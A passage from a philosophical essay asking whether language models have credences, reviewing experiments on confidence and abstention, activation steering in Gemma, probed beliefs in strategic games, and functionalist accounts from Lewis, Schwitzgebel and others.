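In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), also at Google DeepMind, studied the choice between answering a question and abstaining. They tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, and models from DeepSeek and Qwen on 1,000 four-option factual questions. One question asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and its wrong options range from another scientist to "Golden Gate".

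In the first phase, the models had to choose one of the four options. The researchers used the token probability of the chosen option as one measure of confidence. For a second measure, they showed the model its own answer in a separate prompt and asked it to pick one of ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The raw token probabilities were too extreme, so the researchers rescaled them, using 1,000 other questions to find the temperature that best matched them to the model's accuracy. For GPT-4o the temperature was 4.1, which reduces odds of 1,000 to 1 between two options to about 5 to 1. The models gave these answers before they could abstain, so neither measure could simply reflect a decision to abstain.

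The second phase added a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt urged caution and warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although they all did. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6 per cent of the questions. It got 69.1 per cent of the rest right, compared with 63.7 per cent of all the questions in the first phase. Its confidence in the first phase predicted when it would abstain:

log-odds of abstaining = 2.75 − 4.87 × confidence

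According to this formula, GPT-4o abstains about 78 per cent of the time at a confidence of 0.3 and about 16 per cent of the time at 0.9. It is equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of 0.56 (2.75/4.87), which is its implicit decision threshold. Kumaran and colleagues put the threshold at about 0.77, using a version of the formula that also includes question difficulty, so the exact figure is uncertain. If a right answer is worth 1 point and abstaining is worth nothing, a threshold of 0.56 suits someone who loses 1.3 points for a wrong answer, and 0.77 suits someone who loses 3.3. Gemma's threshold was lower, at 0.38.

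A model might instead abstain because a question looks hard or belongs to an unfamiliar subject. To check this, the researchers measured how often GPT-4o got each question right over 20 runs, how closely the Wikipedia text they found matched it, and features of its wording. When they put all of these into one formula, confidence had about ten times the effect of any other factor.

In another phase, the prompt told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold, which varied from 0 to 100 per cent. This test comes closer to the choice clause, because the model has to combine its confidence with a goal from the prompt. GPT-4o's confidence in the first phase and the stated threshold had about equally large effects on whether it abstained. But GPT-4o followed the instruction loosely. At a confidence of 0.8, it should have answered whenever the threshold was below 80 per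 cent, but it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of about 46 per cent.

A one-point rise in confidence should offset a one-point rise in the threshold. It offset 1.80 points for GPT-4o, 1.49 for Qwen, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma. Gemma had hardly responded to the wording that worked for GPT-4o, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that made it abstain every time at a threshold of 100 per cent. This choice ensured that Gemma would abstain at the top of the range, but not that its confidence would determine which questions it abstained on.

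These models were more responsive than those that Wang and colleagues tested, which almost never declined to answer, no matter how large the penalty for a mistake. This may be partly because a stated threshold means the model doesn't have to work out how confident it needs to be.

### Steering a model towards or away from abstaining

The results so far are only predictive. To test for causation, Kumaran and colleagues ran a steering experiment, using only Gemma because they could change its activations. From questions that Gemma had answered correctly with the fifth option present, they picked 25 where its best answer was much more probable than abstaining and 25 where it was only slightly more probable. They computed the steering direction as the difference between the two groups' average activations at the last token before the answer. They then added this direction at various strengths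 while Gemma processed 500 new questions.

Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28 per cent of the questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5 per cent, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0 per cent. These are large effects for a change of at most 6 per cent in the size of the activations. Between the low-confidence and high-confidence extremes, accuracy on the questions Gemma answered fell from 59.2 to 53.7 per cent. If its answers to the questions it answered in both conditions stayed the same, it got about half of the additional questions right.

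Steering might have lowered Gemma's confidence, or it might have left its confidence alone and made it more cautious. A mediation analysis tries to separate such possibilities by dividing an effect among the intermediate steps it could pass through. Kumaran and colleagues measured two:

- a shift in confidence: the change in the probability of the best answer minus the change in the probability of abstaining;
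- a shift in policy: the change in how likely Gemma was to abstain at a given level of confidence in its best answer.

Each unit of steering towards high confidence lowered the log-odds of abstaining by 0.82, which multiplies the odds by 0.44. The shift in confidence accounted for 0.55 of this reduction (67 per cent) and the shift in policy for 0.22 (26 per cent). A further 0.32 came through neither. The three figures add up to more than the total because effects on log-odds don't divide exactly into parts. Including question difficulty made little difference.

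The analysis is weaker evidence than these figures suggest. Gemma always gave the most probable option, so it abstained exactly when abstaining was more probable than every answer. The measure of confidence includes the probability of abstaining, so a large enough shift in it is itself a change of choice. The measure would therefore have accounted for much of the effect even if steering had acted directly on the tendency to abstain.

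The steering direction has a similar problem because the researchers built it from the difference between questions the model answered and questions it abstained on. The direction captures more than abstention, since the two groups differed more in the probability of the best answer (0.64 against 0.29) than in the probability of abstaining (0.12 against 0.27). But the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from each difference. A direction built from the first phase, when the model had no option to abstain, would be cleaner.

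### Confidence or readiness to commit?

In a follow-up study, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), eight models answered questions and rated their confidence without any mention of abstaining. Each model then saw its answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". In Gemma 4 31B, a newer Google model, steering along a direction specific to reported confidence changed how often the model later abstained. The direction came from activations just after the answer, before the prompt offered any choice, so it could not have been a direction for picking the abstain option.

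The study also raises a doubt about what this state is. For each of 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format, Kumaran calculated the chance that an answer the model stood by had a higher rating than one it withheld, and the chance that a right answer had a higher rating than a wrong one. The first chance was higher by 0.16 on average, so the ratings predicted whether the model would stand by an answer better than they predicted whether the answer was right. Calibrated token probabilities predicted both about equally well.

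We should expect a credence to predict a model's decisions better than it predicts the truth. If a model answers whenever its credence is above 0.5, its credence predicts its decisions perfectly, but it can't predict the truth perfectly, because even in a well-calibrated model three in ten answers with a credence of 0.7 are wrong. Kumaran therefore removed from the ratings whatever the token probabilities could predict. In the models that don't reason in writing first, what remained still predicted abstention, with a median score of 0.64, where guessing scores 0.5. It didn't predict whether the answer was right, with a median of 0.49. Something other than the evidence for the answer was influencing both the rating and the decision.

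Probes on Gemma 4 gave a similar result. From the activations just after the answer, one probe predicted the model's later decision with a score of about 0.94, but a probe for whether the answer was correct scored only about 0.66. Kumaran concludes that reported confidence expresses the model's readiness to commit to its answer.

Readiness to commit is different from credence because it also depends on desire. Ruth's readiness to leave her umbrella at home depends on how likely she thinks rain is and how much she minds getting wet. A state that combined the two would be neither a credence nor a desire. But a credence can guide choices even when it is a poor guide to the truth. Someone who trusts every answer that sounds sophisticated is still confident in those answers, however misplaced her trust, and will rate them highly and stand by them.

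We could distinguish these possibilities by changing the stakes, which should affect readiness but not credence. Kumaran repeated the experiment with a prompt that dropped the warning to be cautious. The models abstained less, and their earlier ratings still predicted their decisions better than they predicted the truth. That is consistent with a stable credence and a movable threshold. But a general readiness to stand by some answers more than others would produce the same pattern, since the new prompt could lower the threshold for all answers together.

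### Confidence in an answer and credence in a proposition

When a model answers "David Fincher" and rates its answer at 0.7, it seems to have a credence of 0.7 that Fincher directed *Fight Club*. The answer is right if and only if he did, so a coherent model that knows what it answered must give the same probability to "my answer is right" and "Fincher directed *Fight Club*". But the rating might come from an estimate of the model's own reliability. A student who usually gets 80 per cent of history questions right can be 80 per cent confident in an answer she no longer remembers. She has a credence about herself, that she answered correctly, but no particular credence about the battle or treaty in question.

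A credence of 0.7 that David Fincher directed *Fight Club* leaves 0.3 for all other directors combined, and it should affect the model's credence in related claims, such as that the director of *Fight Club* also made *Seven*. An estimate of reliability has no such consequences, because it would be the same whichever director the model had named.

Token probabilities over the four options are closer than the ratings to credences in propositions, because they divide the total among rival answers. In the abstention study, the two measures correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4, yet in all four models each improved predictions of abstention based on the other alone. A functionalist looking for one state that plays the whole role then has two candidates, and the decision to abstain seems to depend on both. Probes at the last token before the answer accounted for 58 per cent of the variation in calibrated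 token probabilities and 39 per cent of the variation in the ratings, so Kumaran and colleagues suggest that both are partial readings of a richer state. If they are right, that state is a better candidate than either measure.

In the experiment that copied activations between questions, the copied state changed the rating of an answer to a completely different question. The state at the line break therefore apparently carries a degree of confidence without carrying the proposition. This fits the reliability view, but it also fits the view that the model has credences. A credence in a network could have two parts, with the degree stored at the line break and the proposition stored in the tokens of the question and answer. The copied degree would then apply to whichever proposition those tokens express. The experiment measured only the rating, so deciding between these views would require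 testing whether changing the state at the line break also changes the model's inferences from its answer.

### Beliefs about an opponent

Games avoid this problem because the uncertain matter is what another player will do or which card he holds. Suppose two players each choose A or B. If a model plays A, it gets 8 points when its opponent plays A and 2 when he plays B. If it plays B, it gets 4 and 6 points respectively. If its credence that the opponent will play A is p, its expected score is 2 + 6p for playing A and 6 − 2p for playing B, so A is better when p is above 0.5. A model that uses its credence should switch moves when the credence crosses that threshold.

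*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B on repeated games of this type, a simplified form of poker, and The Chameleon, in which players try to identify the one who doesn't know a secret word. The researchers trained linear probes on the activations at the last token before each move to predict facts such as how often the opponent plays A. They also asked the models for the same facts in words. The probes were closer to the truth than the models' answers in four of five comparisons. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, where the researchers had to use a cruder method of reading the activations.

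To find out whether the probes were computing the estimates themselves, they trained an equally simple predictor on the information stated in the prompt. It did nearly as well as the probe at estimating how often the opponent plays A, which takes little more than counting past moves. On harder questions, such as which of two types of player the opponent is, it did hardly better than chance, so the network must have processed the history in some way. They define the model's "internal beliefs" as the most accurate estimates that a linear probe can recover, and don't assume that the model uses them. Without evidence that it does, a functionalist would call these estimates information rather than beliefs.

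These estimates became less responsive as the games went on. Suppose one type of opponent plays A 28 per cent of the time and the other type 63 per cent. Each time the opponent plays A, the log-odds of the second type should rise by 0.81, whether in the first round or the tenth. Llama's probed estimates moved by about the right amount in early rounds but too little in later ones. The correlation between expected and observed updates, called the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 in the repeated games and by turn 3 in the other two. The coefficient for reported beliefs fell too.

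The researchers then steered the models, using the probe's own weights as the direction, and compared the results with what each model did when the opponent really had the strategy or card in question. In the repeated games, steering moved the model's play closer to this baseline in around 70 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. In poker, steering gpt-oss did no better than chance. Steering also failed in The Chameleon, though the direction used there was the same crude reading that had failed as a probe. The estimates therefore have some causal influence on choices, but it is much weaker than the effect of steering on abstention.

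In the repeated games, the best reply to the probed estimate would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95 per cent of cases. This figure exaggerates the models' failure to act on the estimates, because the researchers scored each model by the probabilities it gave to the two moves, so giving the worse move any probability counts as a loss. They also drew the payoffs at random, and in half of all such games one move pays more whatever the opponent does. A model that gives the worse move some probability in those games is playing badly, but not because it has failed to use a belief about its opponent.

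Other results are harder to explain away. Llama achieved only 34.4 per cent of the possible improvement over random play. Playing the best reply to its probed estimate would have secured 96.2 per cent of the remainder. The models often gave A a probability above 0.9 when it was the better move, but gave B much less when B was better. They favoured the letter A even when the researchers listed B first. Writing the probed estimate into the prompt reduced this bias and changed the models' play considerably, but did not reliably increase their scores.

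The result hardest to reconcile with a causal reading comes from games in which the two types of opponent had different payoffs, so that the model had to work out how each would play. The probes performed worst in these games, sometimes near chance, yet in tests of how well the models played, Llama chose the best move against the actual opponent 94 per cent of the time. It probably wasn't relying on an estimate of the opponent's type, and may have responded directly to the payoffs and past moves instead.

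If steering has only a weak effect, the model may have an accurate belief but convert it badly into action, or it may act on some other state that the probe only partly captures. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* treats both as ways in which available information fails to reach the decision, but a functionalist has to separate them. In the first case, the probed estimate is a credence that the model uses poorly. In the second, the estimate isn't the model's credence, though the state that drives the action might be. Newer models may convert their beliefs into action better. For GPT-5.4 mini, which the researchers could test only through its reports and choices, the gap largely closed in games with two moves but reopened in games with three.

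### Is abstention enough for the choice role?

Abstaining is partly a trained behaviour, since developers can reward a chatbot for admitting ignorance and penalize it for making things up. It can still be evidence, because a functionalist cares about what a state does now, whatever process produced it. Kumaran modelled his two-stage test on experiments in which a rat picks the left or right port according to a smell, then either waits for a delayed reward or leaves and starts again. The rat also has to learn the task, and researchers still treat its willingness to wait as a sign of its confidence.

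Abstention is only one kind of choice, and a state that only made a model say "I don't know" more or less often would be closer to a habit of caution than to a credence. The abstention study also included a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, so a model that took this into account could abstain because it was confident that all four options were wrong. The phase with stated thresholds is better evidence, since a habit of caution alone would not explain why GPT-4o's choices depended on both its confidence and the number in the prompt. But Kumaran and colleagues steered only Gemma, and only with the cautious prompt that stated no threshold, so they showed the causal effect and the sensitivity to a goal in separate experiments.

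A credence should also influence more than one kind of decision. If steering lowers a model's credence that Fincher directed *Fight Club*, the model should be less willing to bet on it, more likely to look it up, and more likely to accept a user's correction. Pal and colleagues measured choices like these without changing anything inside the models, and found them only moderately consistent with the models' confidence. The steering experiments on abstention didn't test whether the state that makes Gemma withhold an answer also affects these other choices.

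## If a state plays only part of the role, is it a credence?

Kumaran and colleagues' steering experiment on Gemma tests only one part of the credence role, the decision to withhold an answer. Other experiments test other parts, usually with different states. Whether a state that plays only part of the role is a credence depends on which part is missing and on which of two easily confused senses of "partial" is meant.

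### Degrees of belief and degrees of being a belief

Ramsey called credences partial beliefs. Ruth's credence of 0.3 in rain is partial in his sense because she is far from certain, but it is fully a credence. It rises when she sees clouds, affects what she expects of the match, and bears on whether she takes her umbrella. A state can also be partial because it plays only some of the role of a credence, or plays it badly. A model might contain a state that has a value of 0.99 for rain but hardly influences anything the model does. That state would barely count as a belief, if it counted at all, even though 0.99 is close to certainty.

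A state's value and how much of the credence role it plays are separate scales, and we can't combine them into one number. A state with a value of 0.9 that plays half the role is not a credence of 0.45, just as an unreliable thermometer that reads 30 degrees doesn't show that the temperature is 15.

An experimenter can still mistake one kind of partiality for the other. To predict choices under unfamiliar instructions, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* uses the formula

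log-odds of acting = α + β × (log-odds of z − log-odds of t),

where z is the model's degree of belief and t is the decision threshold that the prompt implies. Take α to be 0. Suppose t is 0.5 and a model acts three times in four. Its degree of belief might be 0.9, with a weak grip on its choices (β = 0.5), or 0.57, with a firm grip (β = 4). Nothing at that threshold separates the two. If the prompt raises the threshold to 0.8, a confident model with a weak grip still acts about 60 per cent of the time, while a hesitant model with a firm grip acts about 1 per cent of the time.

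### Weak, lopsided and divided roles

A state can fall short by playing every part of the role weakly. If dark clouds raised Ruth's log-odds of rain by 0.7 instead of 1.39, and she then became slightly more doubtful about the match and slightly more inclined to take her umbrella, all three clauses would hold, but weakly.

A lopsided state plays one part of the role well and another hardly at all. For example, Ruth's opinion about rain might respond perfectly to the clouds while she still expects the match to go ahead and leaves her umbrella at home. A forecaster who no longer cares about the weather might be in such a state.

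In a divided system, different states play different parts. One state in Ruth responds to the clouds and makes her say "63 per cent", and a separate habit, triggered by the colour of the sky, makes her pick up the umbrella. Her behaviour might look flawless. But the Ramsey sentence for credence requires that

there is an X such that X changes with evidence, X affects related opinions and X weights choices,

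and a divided system guarantees only that

there is an X that changes with evidence, a Y that affects related opinions and a Z that weights choices.

The second sentence can be true when the first is false. However, if the states are connected, so that X produces Y and Y produces Z, the three together form one larger state that plays the whole role, as a memory in one part of a brain might guide a decision in another. Researchers could test for this by changing X and checking whether Y and Z change as a result.

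### What the experiments cover

The table compares the main candidates on the three clauses. A dash means the study in that row did not test that clause.

| Candidate state | Updating | Inference | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Imran and colleagues: right direction, too small | Betz and Richardson: spread only after self-training | Kumaran and colleagues: predict abstention |
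| Answer frequencies | Kim and colleagues: rise with true evidence | Xu and colleagues: firmer when related answers are right | Pal and colleagues: moderate agreement |
| Reported probabilities | Filbry and colleagues: poor without written reasoning, better with it | Yamin and colleagues: fit together imperfectly | Smolin and Wilder: good guide in the strongest models |
| Probed estimates in games | *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*: about right early, too small later | – | Same study: steering has a weak effect |
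| Confidence state after an answer | – | – | Kumaran: steering changes abstention |
| Latent degree of belief, z | – | – | Smolin and Wilder: one number predicts choices |

Each of the first three rows looks complete only because it combines different models, tasks and methods. Imran and colleagues measured updating in small base models, and Kumaran and colleagues measured abstention mainly in fine-tuned ones. No state in the table was tested on all three clauses in one model. The probed estimates in games come closest, because researchers used the same probes to study updating and to find the direction for steering.

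The evidence is weakest in the inference column. Apart from Betz and Richardson's self-training, the entries there compare finished answers. The claims that Slocum and colleagues implanted in a model did affect its answers to other questions, but those results are about belief, not degrees of belief. Where the table has a gap, we don't know whether the state fails to play that part of the role or just hasn't been tested for it.

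### The nearest thing to a credence

Suppose Lewis's detective named the wrong room, and Z actually received the lead pipe in the library. The listeners would still take Z to be Mustard if Mustard did everything else in the story. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, Lewis allowed that when nothing fits a theory perfectly, its terms can name whatever comes nearest, provided that it comes near enough. On this view, conservative updating is a similar mismatch, and a model's state could still be a credence if it fits the rest of the role closely enough.

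We also have to judge how well all the mental states fit their roles together. Elliott, in *Of Mice and Madmen*, explains that the best overall assignment can identify a mental state with a physical state that fits its role poorly on its own. Wang and colleagues' models almost never declined to answer, so their confidence seems not to guide their choices if they want only points. It fits the role better if they also have a strong desire to answer. However, an investigator who may add any desire can make almost any state fit, which is why Yamin and colleagues restricted the preferences their test allowed.

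It is harder to say how much of the role a state must play to count as a credence. A thermostat has a state that responds to temperature and controls a boiler. That state is the closest thing the thermostat has to a credence that the room is cold, but few people would call it one, and it plays no part in inference. Ruth's credence in rain lets evidence about the sky affect her decision about a match or, when she has a different goal, about laundry. The thermostat's state only connects one kind of input to one switch. It seems reasonable to require that a credence let evidence on one subject affect choices about another, even if imperfectly. Then a state that does all of this weakly is a better candidate than one that does part of it perfectly. Gemma's confidence state might meet that standard, but the evidence so far shows it affecting only one kind of behavior.

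### Credences by degrees

Among Smolin and Wilder's nine models, coherence rose gradually with general ability. A line between models that have credences and models that don't may therefore separate two that behave almost identically. It would be more natural to treat being a credence as a matter of degree, as Herrmann and Levinstein do with their four conditions on belief-like patterns.

Knowing how well a state plays each of the three parts of the role doesn't settle how much of a credence it is overall. Suppose we score each part from 0 to 1. State A scores 0.9 for updating, 0.9 for inference and 0.1 for choice, while state B scores 0.6 for all three. A is slightly more of a credence if we average the scores (0.63 to 0.60), but B is more of one if we multiply them (0.22 to 0.08) or take the lowest (0.6 to 0.1). The idea of a functional role doesn't determine which rule is right. Averaging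 does seem wrong at the extremes, because a state that lacked one part entirely could still count as two-thirds of a credence. We wouldn't call a device that lures mice but never catches any two-thirds of a mousetrap, though we would call one that catches a third of them a poor mousetrap.

A defender doesn't need the single number. She can say that one state is more of a credence than another only when it does at least as well on every clause and better on at least one, and otherwise report the three scores. Many pairs of states, including A and B, then can't be ranked, but some useful comparisons are still possible. For example, she can compare the larger and smaller Qwen models in Imran and colleagues' test of updating if they score equally on the other clauses.

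### No fact of the matter

People also have states that only partly fit the role of belief. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls this in-between believing. Someone who shared a room with a student called Guericke twenty years ago may be unable to recall the name when a friend asks, yet recognize it at once in a list. Schwitzgebel treats belief as having a characteristic set of dispositions. When someone has only some of them, he thinks neither "yes" nor "no" is the right answer to whether that person believes his room-mate's name was Guericke. Once we have said which dispositions the person has, a "yes" or "no" would add nothing.

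In-between believing is different from having a credence of 0.5. A credence of 0.5 that a coin will land heads is an ordinary credence, whereas the man who half-remembers the name might act with complete confidence on one occasion and fail to recall it on the next.

Lewis reached a similar position through a different argument. He held that the correct assignment of mental states is the one that best fits the general truths about how mental states behave. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), he added that if several assignments fit equally well, a person's attitudes are indeterminate wherever the assignments conflict. We may then attribute to the person only the attitudes that all these assignments share or, "more daringly", every attitude that any of them includes.

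The more cautious option gives usable results for a model. Suppose that its calibrated token probability for an answer is 0.9, its rating is 0.6, and both play the role equally well. Both numbers are above 0.5, so the model is more confident than not and should bet on the answer at even odds. But if a bet is favourable only above 0.75, the token probability favours it and the rating does not, and on this view there is no fact about whether the model's credence favours that bet.

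Goldstein and Levinstein mention the possibility that our concepts have no determinate application to language models, and that we should design better ones, but they don't examine it. The danger is that we will say there is "no fact of the matter" when we just don't know the answer. The room-mate case is convincing because we can imagine knowing everything about the man's dispositions and still hesitating. For models, most of the evidence in the table's inference column is missing, and filling it in might settle the question. It is reasonable to conclude that there is no fact about whether a state is a credence if we know the state's whole profile, but we are close to knowing that for few of the candidates in the table.

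### Schmedences and quasi-beliefs

A model's states might instead belong to a kind of their own. Keeling and Street coin the word "schmedences" for states that resemble credences in certain respects without being credences, though they use it only to mark a contrast. They argue that researchers who attribute confidence to a model mean the state that plays the same causal and explanatory role in the model as credence plays in a person. If models had schmedences rather than credences, those researchers' statements would be false, even if every figure in them was useful.

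The best case for schmedences comes from how models' internal states are organised. Keeling and Street point out that an internal record of which propositions are true need not consist of propositions paired with degrees of confidence. The confidence state that Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues copied between questions may be a degree of confidence that isn't attached to any proposition. If it attached only to "my last answer" and not to the claim that answer made, it would be unlike Ruth's credence in rain.

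For a functionalist, however, credences are multiply realizable, so only a difference in role, not in how the state is built, would be a reason to postulate a different kind of state. The schmedence theorist therefore has to identify such a difference, and she can do so by proposing that the state is an estimate of the model's own reliability. Unlike a credence in the model's answer, this estimate would not affect its confidence in related claims. That is a prediction about the missing entries under inference. If it failed, her claim that the state belongs to another kind would be only a difference in terminology.

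Quasi-beliefs sound like schmedences but serve a different purpose. The philosopher David Chalmers says that a system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as though it had the belief, whether or not it really does. The abstract for his talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (Bay Area Science, 2026) describes models as "at least" quasi-agents, which leaves room for them to be full agents. The essay *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) objects that philosophers must eventually determine whether a model has a quasi-belief or an actual one.

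For a functionalist, the program that looks up all its choices in a table has quasi-credences but no credences. Smolin and Wilder's z is also a quasi-credence, because they inferred it from behaviour alone. It would be a credence if a state in the network both carried that number and played a credence's role. "Quasi-" is useful while we lack evidence about the inside of a model, but a functionalist has no reason to keep it once we find such a state.

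### A useful device

One could also accept every result and deny that models have anything like beliefs. Millière and Buckner describe fictionalism, on which we pretend that models have attitudes because it makes conversation easier, as a milder form of scepticism. A fictionalist can accept that the predictions are good. Smolin and Wilder fitted their formula to two subject areas and two ways of framing a decision, then tested it on a third subject area and a third framing. It still accounted for roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the strongest models' choices. They say that a sceptic could accept all this and deny that it is evidence of belief.

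The natural objection is that if we can predict what a model will do in a new subject area by supposing that it has a certain degree of belief, the simplest explanation is that something in the model corresponds to that degree. Steering supports this objection, because researchers could not intervene on a degree of belief that was only a fiction.

The fictionalist has a fair answer for z. If training had made several separate mechanisms accurate, one number would summarise their outputs even though no single state produced them. Similarly, an average household size of 2.4 helps predict demand for bread, although no household has 2.4 people. This answer doesn't work for steering results, because researchers changed one state and the choices changed. The fictional reading is therefore most plausible where the evidence is purely behavioural.

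Cappelen and Dever, in Millière and Buckner's summary, reject the pretence from the opposite side. They argue that we speak literally when we say that models answer questions, and that answering a question presupposes beliefs and intentions, so anyone who accepts that models answer questions must accept that they have both. This argument doesn't show that models have credences. A ticket machine answers the question of what a ticket costs without having any. If someone replies that the machine only "answers" in a loose sense, we need to look inside a model to find out which sense applies to it.

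### Mad pain and a model's population

Lewis wanted to allow for individuals in whom a mental state plays the wrong role altogether. In *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* (1980), he imagined a madman whose pain comes from moderate exercise on an empty stomach. The pain makes him think about mathematics and snap his fingers, and he has no wish to be rid of it. Lewis also imagined a Martian who winces and groans as we do, but whose pain consists of the inflation of small cavities in his feet. He thought that both are in pain, the Martian because he is in the state that plays the pain role in Martians, and the madman because he is in the state that plays it in human beings, although it does not play it in him.

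On Lewis's definition, a state plays a role for a population if it has the right causes and effects in members of that population, with few exceptions. Elliott distinguishes this from verifying the role, which is playing it in one individual. Lewis extended the idea to belief with the example of a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. A certain hardware state counts as the state of having a particular number in register 17 because of what it does in 58Cs generally. A defective 58C in that state also has the number in the register, even if the fault stops the state from having its usual effects.

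A language model seems like an ideal case, because a company runs many instances with identical weights. If a pattern of activations plays the credence role in most of them, an instance thrown off by a strange prompt would still have the credence. It would be like a defective calculator or Lewis's madman.

Other populations work less well. Lewis thought several considerations help to choose one: that it is us, since the concept is ours; that the individual belongs to it; that he is not exceptional in it; and that it is a natural kind, such as a species. Language models are a kind, loosely speaking, but the direction that carries confidence in Gemma doesn't carry it in Llama, so no single state recurs across them. Lewis conceded that people's brains might vary so much that the relevant kind contains only one person and the ways he might have been. By the same principle, each set of weights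 would be its own kind. Humans can't be the population for a model either, because a mad human is in a brain state that people are normally in, and a model is not in any human brain state.

By appealing to the population, we can say that a state is still a credence in an instance where it fails to play the full role. We can't defend a whole model this way, because Lewis insisted that failures must be exceptional. Most of the shortfalls in the table are averages over hundreds of prompts, and a tendency to update too little in typical instances is part of the role the state actually plays. If anything, the appeal to a population weakens the case for credences, since one instance that updated perfectly would be no evidence that the state is a credence in the rest.

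Counting instances also raises a problem for models that hardly arises for people. Elliott imagines that a man called Slim, in whom some state has unusual effects, is cloned a dozen times on a remote island. If only actual individuals counted, the clones could change which effects are typical, and so change what Slim's neighbour is thinking, although nothing about the neighbour has changed. A developer could easily do this to a model by running one odd prompt a billion times. Elliott takes cases like Slim's as a reason to include possible individuals as well as actual ones. For a model, that means including the prompts it might receive, and someone then has to say which possible prompts are normal.

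Large populations create a further difficulty, which Elliott illustrates with six mice. Three have mostly a-type neurons and behave in an a-like way, and three have mostly b-type neurons and behave in a b-like way. The obvious grouping puts each trio in its own mental state. But if "few exceptions" permits one per group, we can swap one mouse from each trio, and the new grouping is also acceptable. Any mouse can therefore be put in either state by some acceptable grouping. Similarly, we could regroup a model's instances so that any one of them counts as a mad member of the wrong group. Elliott considers two repairs, preferring groupings with fewer exceptions and preferring groupings by natural states, and argues against the first. The second is easier to apply to a network than to a brain, because a single direction in the activations is a simple state and "that direction, except in this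 one conversation" is not.

### Weights, instance or character?

So far it has been enough to say that "the model" has the state. But a credence belongs to someone, and a language model offers several candidates. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, distinguish the following:

- the model, meaning its architecture and weights;
- the physical instance, a piece of hardware running the model;
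- the virtual instance, the model as it runs in one conversation, whatever hardware does the work;
- the thread, a sequence of virtual instances, possibly of different models, that take over a conversation from one another;
- the persona, a stable character with its own beliefs, values and traits.

A model's weights are a poor candidate for what holds credences about tomorrow's weather. Chalmers objects that a model doesn't change during a conversation, and a thing that can't change can't meet the role's requirement to update as it reads. The hardware is no better a candidate, since one conversation may run in New York, then Texas, then California, while a single chip handles many conversations at once.

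The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that only the transcript and the weights persist between one run of the network and the next, and that this is too little for a mind to continue. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the network also uses what it computed for earlier tokens. When a model had to write a line rhyming with "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" became active before the line began and steered the wording towards that word. The finding that Gemma stores its confidence at a line break and uses it when a later request arrives is a similar case, closer to credence. In both cases, the state lasts from one token to the next without appearing in the text.

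This favours the virtual instance over the thread, which Chalmers prefers. Suppose a user describes dark clouds, and the first model's state for rain goes to 0.63, but it writes only "You might want an umbrella." The service then hands the conversation to another model, which reads the transcript and arrives at 0.5. If the thread has a credence, it has dropped by 0.13 without any evidence. If each instance has its own, neither credence has changed without evidence. When the same model resumes on a new server, it recomputes nearly the same internal states from the transcript, so the credence either continues or comes back as it was.

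Beckmann and Butlin report work by Lampinen and colleagues on a direction that marks claims as true or false, where the marking depends on the character the model has adopted. Gilg and colleagues found the same for preferences. A direction that is strongly active for creative writing when the model plays the default assistant becomes active for writing a phishing email when it plays a malicious character. A probe may therefore measure what the current character accepts, and a flat-earther persona could have a different credence about the Earth from the assistant, even though both run on the same weights. So Beckmann and Butlin add two candidates to the virtual instance, a persona in one conversation and a persona of the model across conversations.

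The choice matters because different bearers could play different parts of the credence role. Goldstein and Levinstein say that questions about representation primarily concern the language model, while questions about action concern the chatbot built on it. Suppose we assign inference to the weights, where training stored the connections between claims, updating to the instance, which reads the evidence, and choice to the character, which has the preferences. Every part of the role is then filled, but none of the three has the credence. The weights don't learn about the clouds, the instance has no desires to combine with its opinions, and the character doesn't do the updating.

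The assignment is a mistake, because these bearers overlap. An instance includes the weights, so it makes the inferences they dispose it to make. An instance also adopts the character, and the character's preferences act through the instance's activations. Beckmann and Butlin describe an approach from Shiller that starts with the functional pattern and uses it to determine where the mind is. On this approach, the bearer of a credence is whatever contains all three parts of the role, and the smallest such thing is an instance that has adopted one character.

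That answer has the drawback of making credences numerous and short-lived. If a user tells the assistant about the clouds and then asks it to play a pirate, the pirate's answers may or may not reflect that evidence. If they don't, the credence lasted only as long as the assistant character. There would also be a separate credence for every conversation about rain. These credences could still be related, because the weights give them a common starting point. In Smolin and Wilder's branching experiment, one instance's reports usually helped to predict another's decisions.

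### Shortfalls that people share

Smolin and Wilder point out that people have all the faults that critics cite when they deny that models have beliefs. People contradict themselves when a question is framed differently, state probabilities that violate the axioms of probability, and act against their stated opinions. They also update too little on evidence, by about as much as small base models do. If these faults don't show that people lack credences, they don't show that models lack them either.

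This argument answers an objection, but it isn't evidence that models have credences. A state can fall short of the role and still be a credence, but not every state that falls short is one. We need to know which shortfalls are like those of humans. In a shortfall of degree, the state depends on the right things but too weakly, and the shortfall tends to shrink when conditions improve. In a shortfall of kind, the state doesn't depend on something it should, or it depends on something irrelevant to the claim, and the shortfall persists even when the system is clearly able to do better.

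Framing effects in models look like a matter of degree, since they largely disappear in the strongest models. Conservatism also looks like a matter of degree, at least where models can reason in writing. Inconsistency between separate conversations may not be a shortfall, because if credences belong to instances, two instances that disagree are no more incoherent than two people who disagree.

The indifference to penalties that Wang and colleagues found is a stronger candidate for a difference in kind. Most people are careless when stakes are small and become careful when the penalty for a mistake is a hundred times larger, but these models hardly became more careful. Other models did adjust when the prompt named a confidence threshold, so the dependence isn't missing everywhere. The state may be available for choices of one form and not another, which would make it lopsided.

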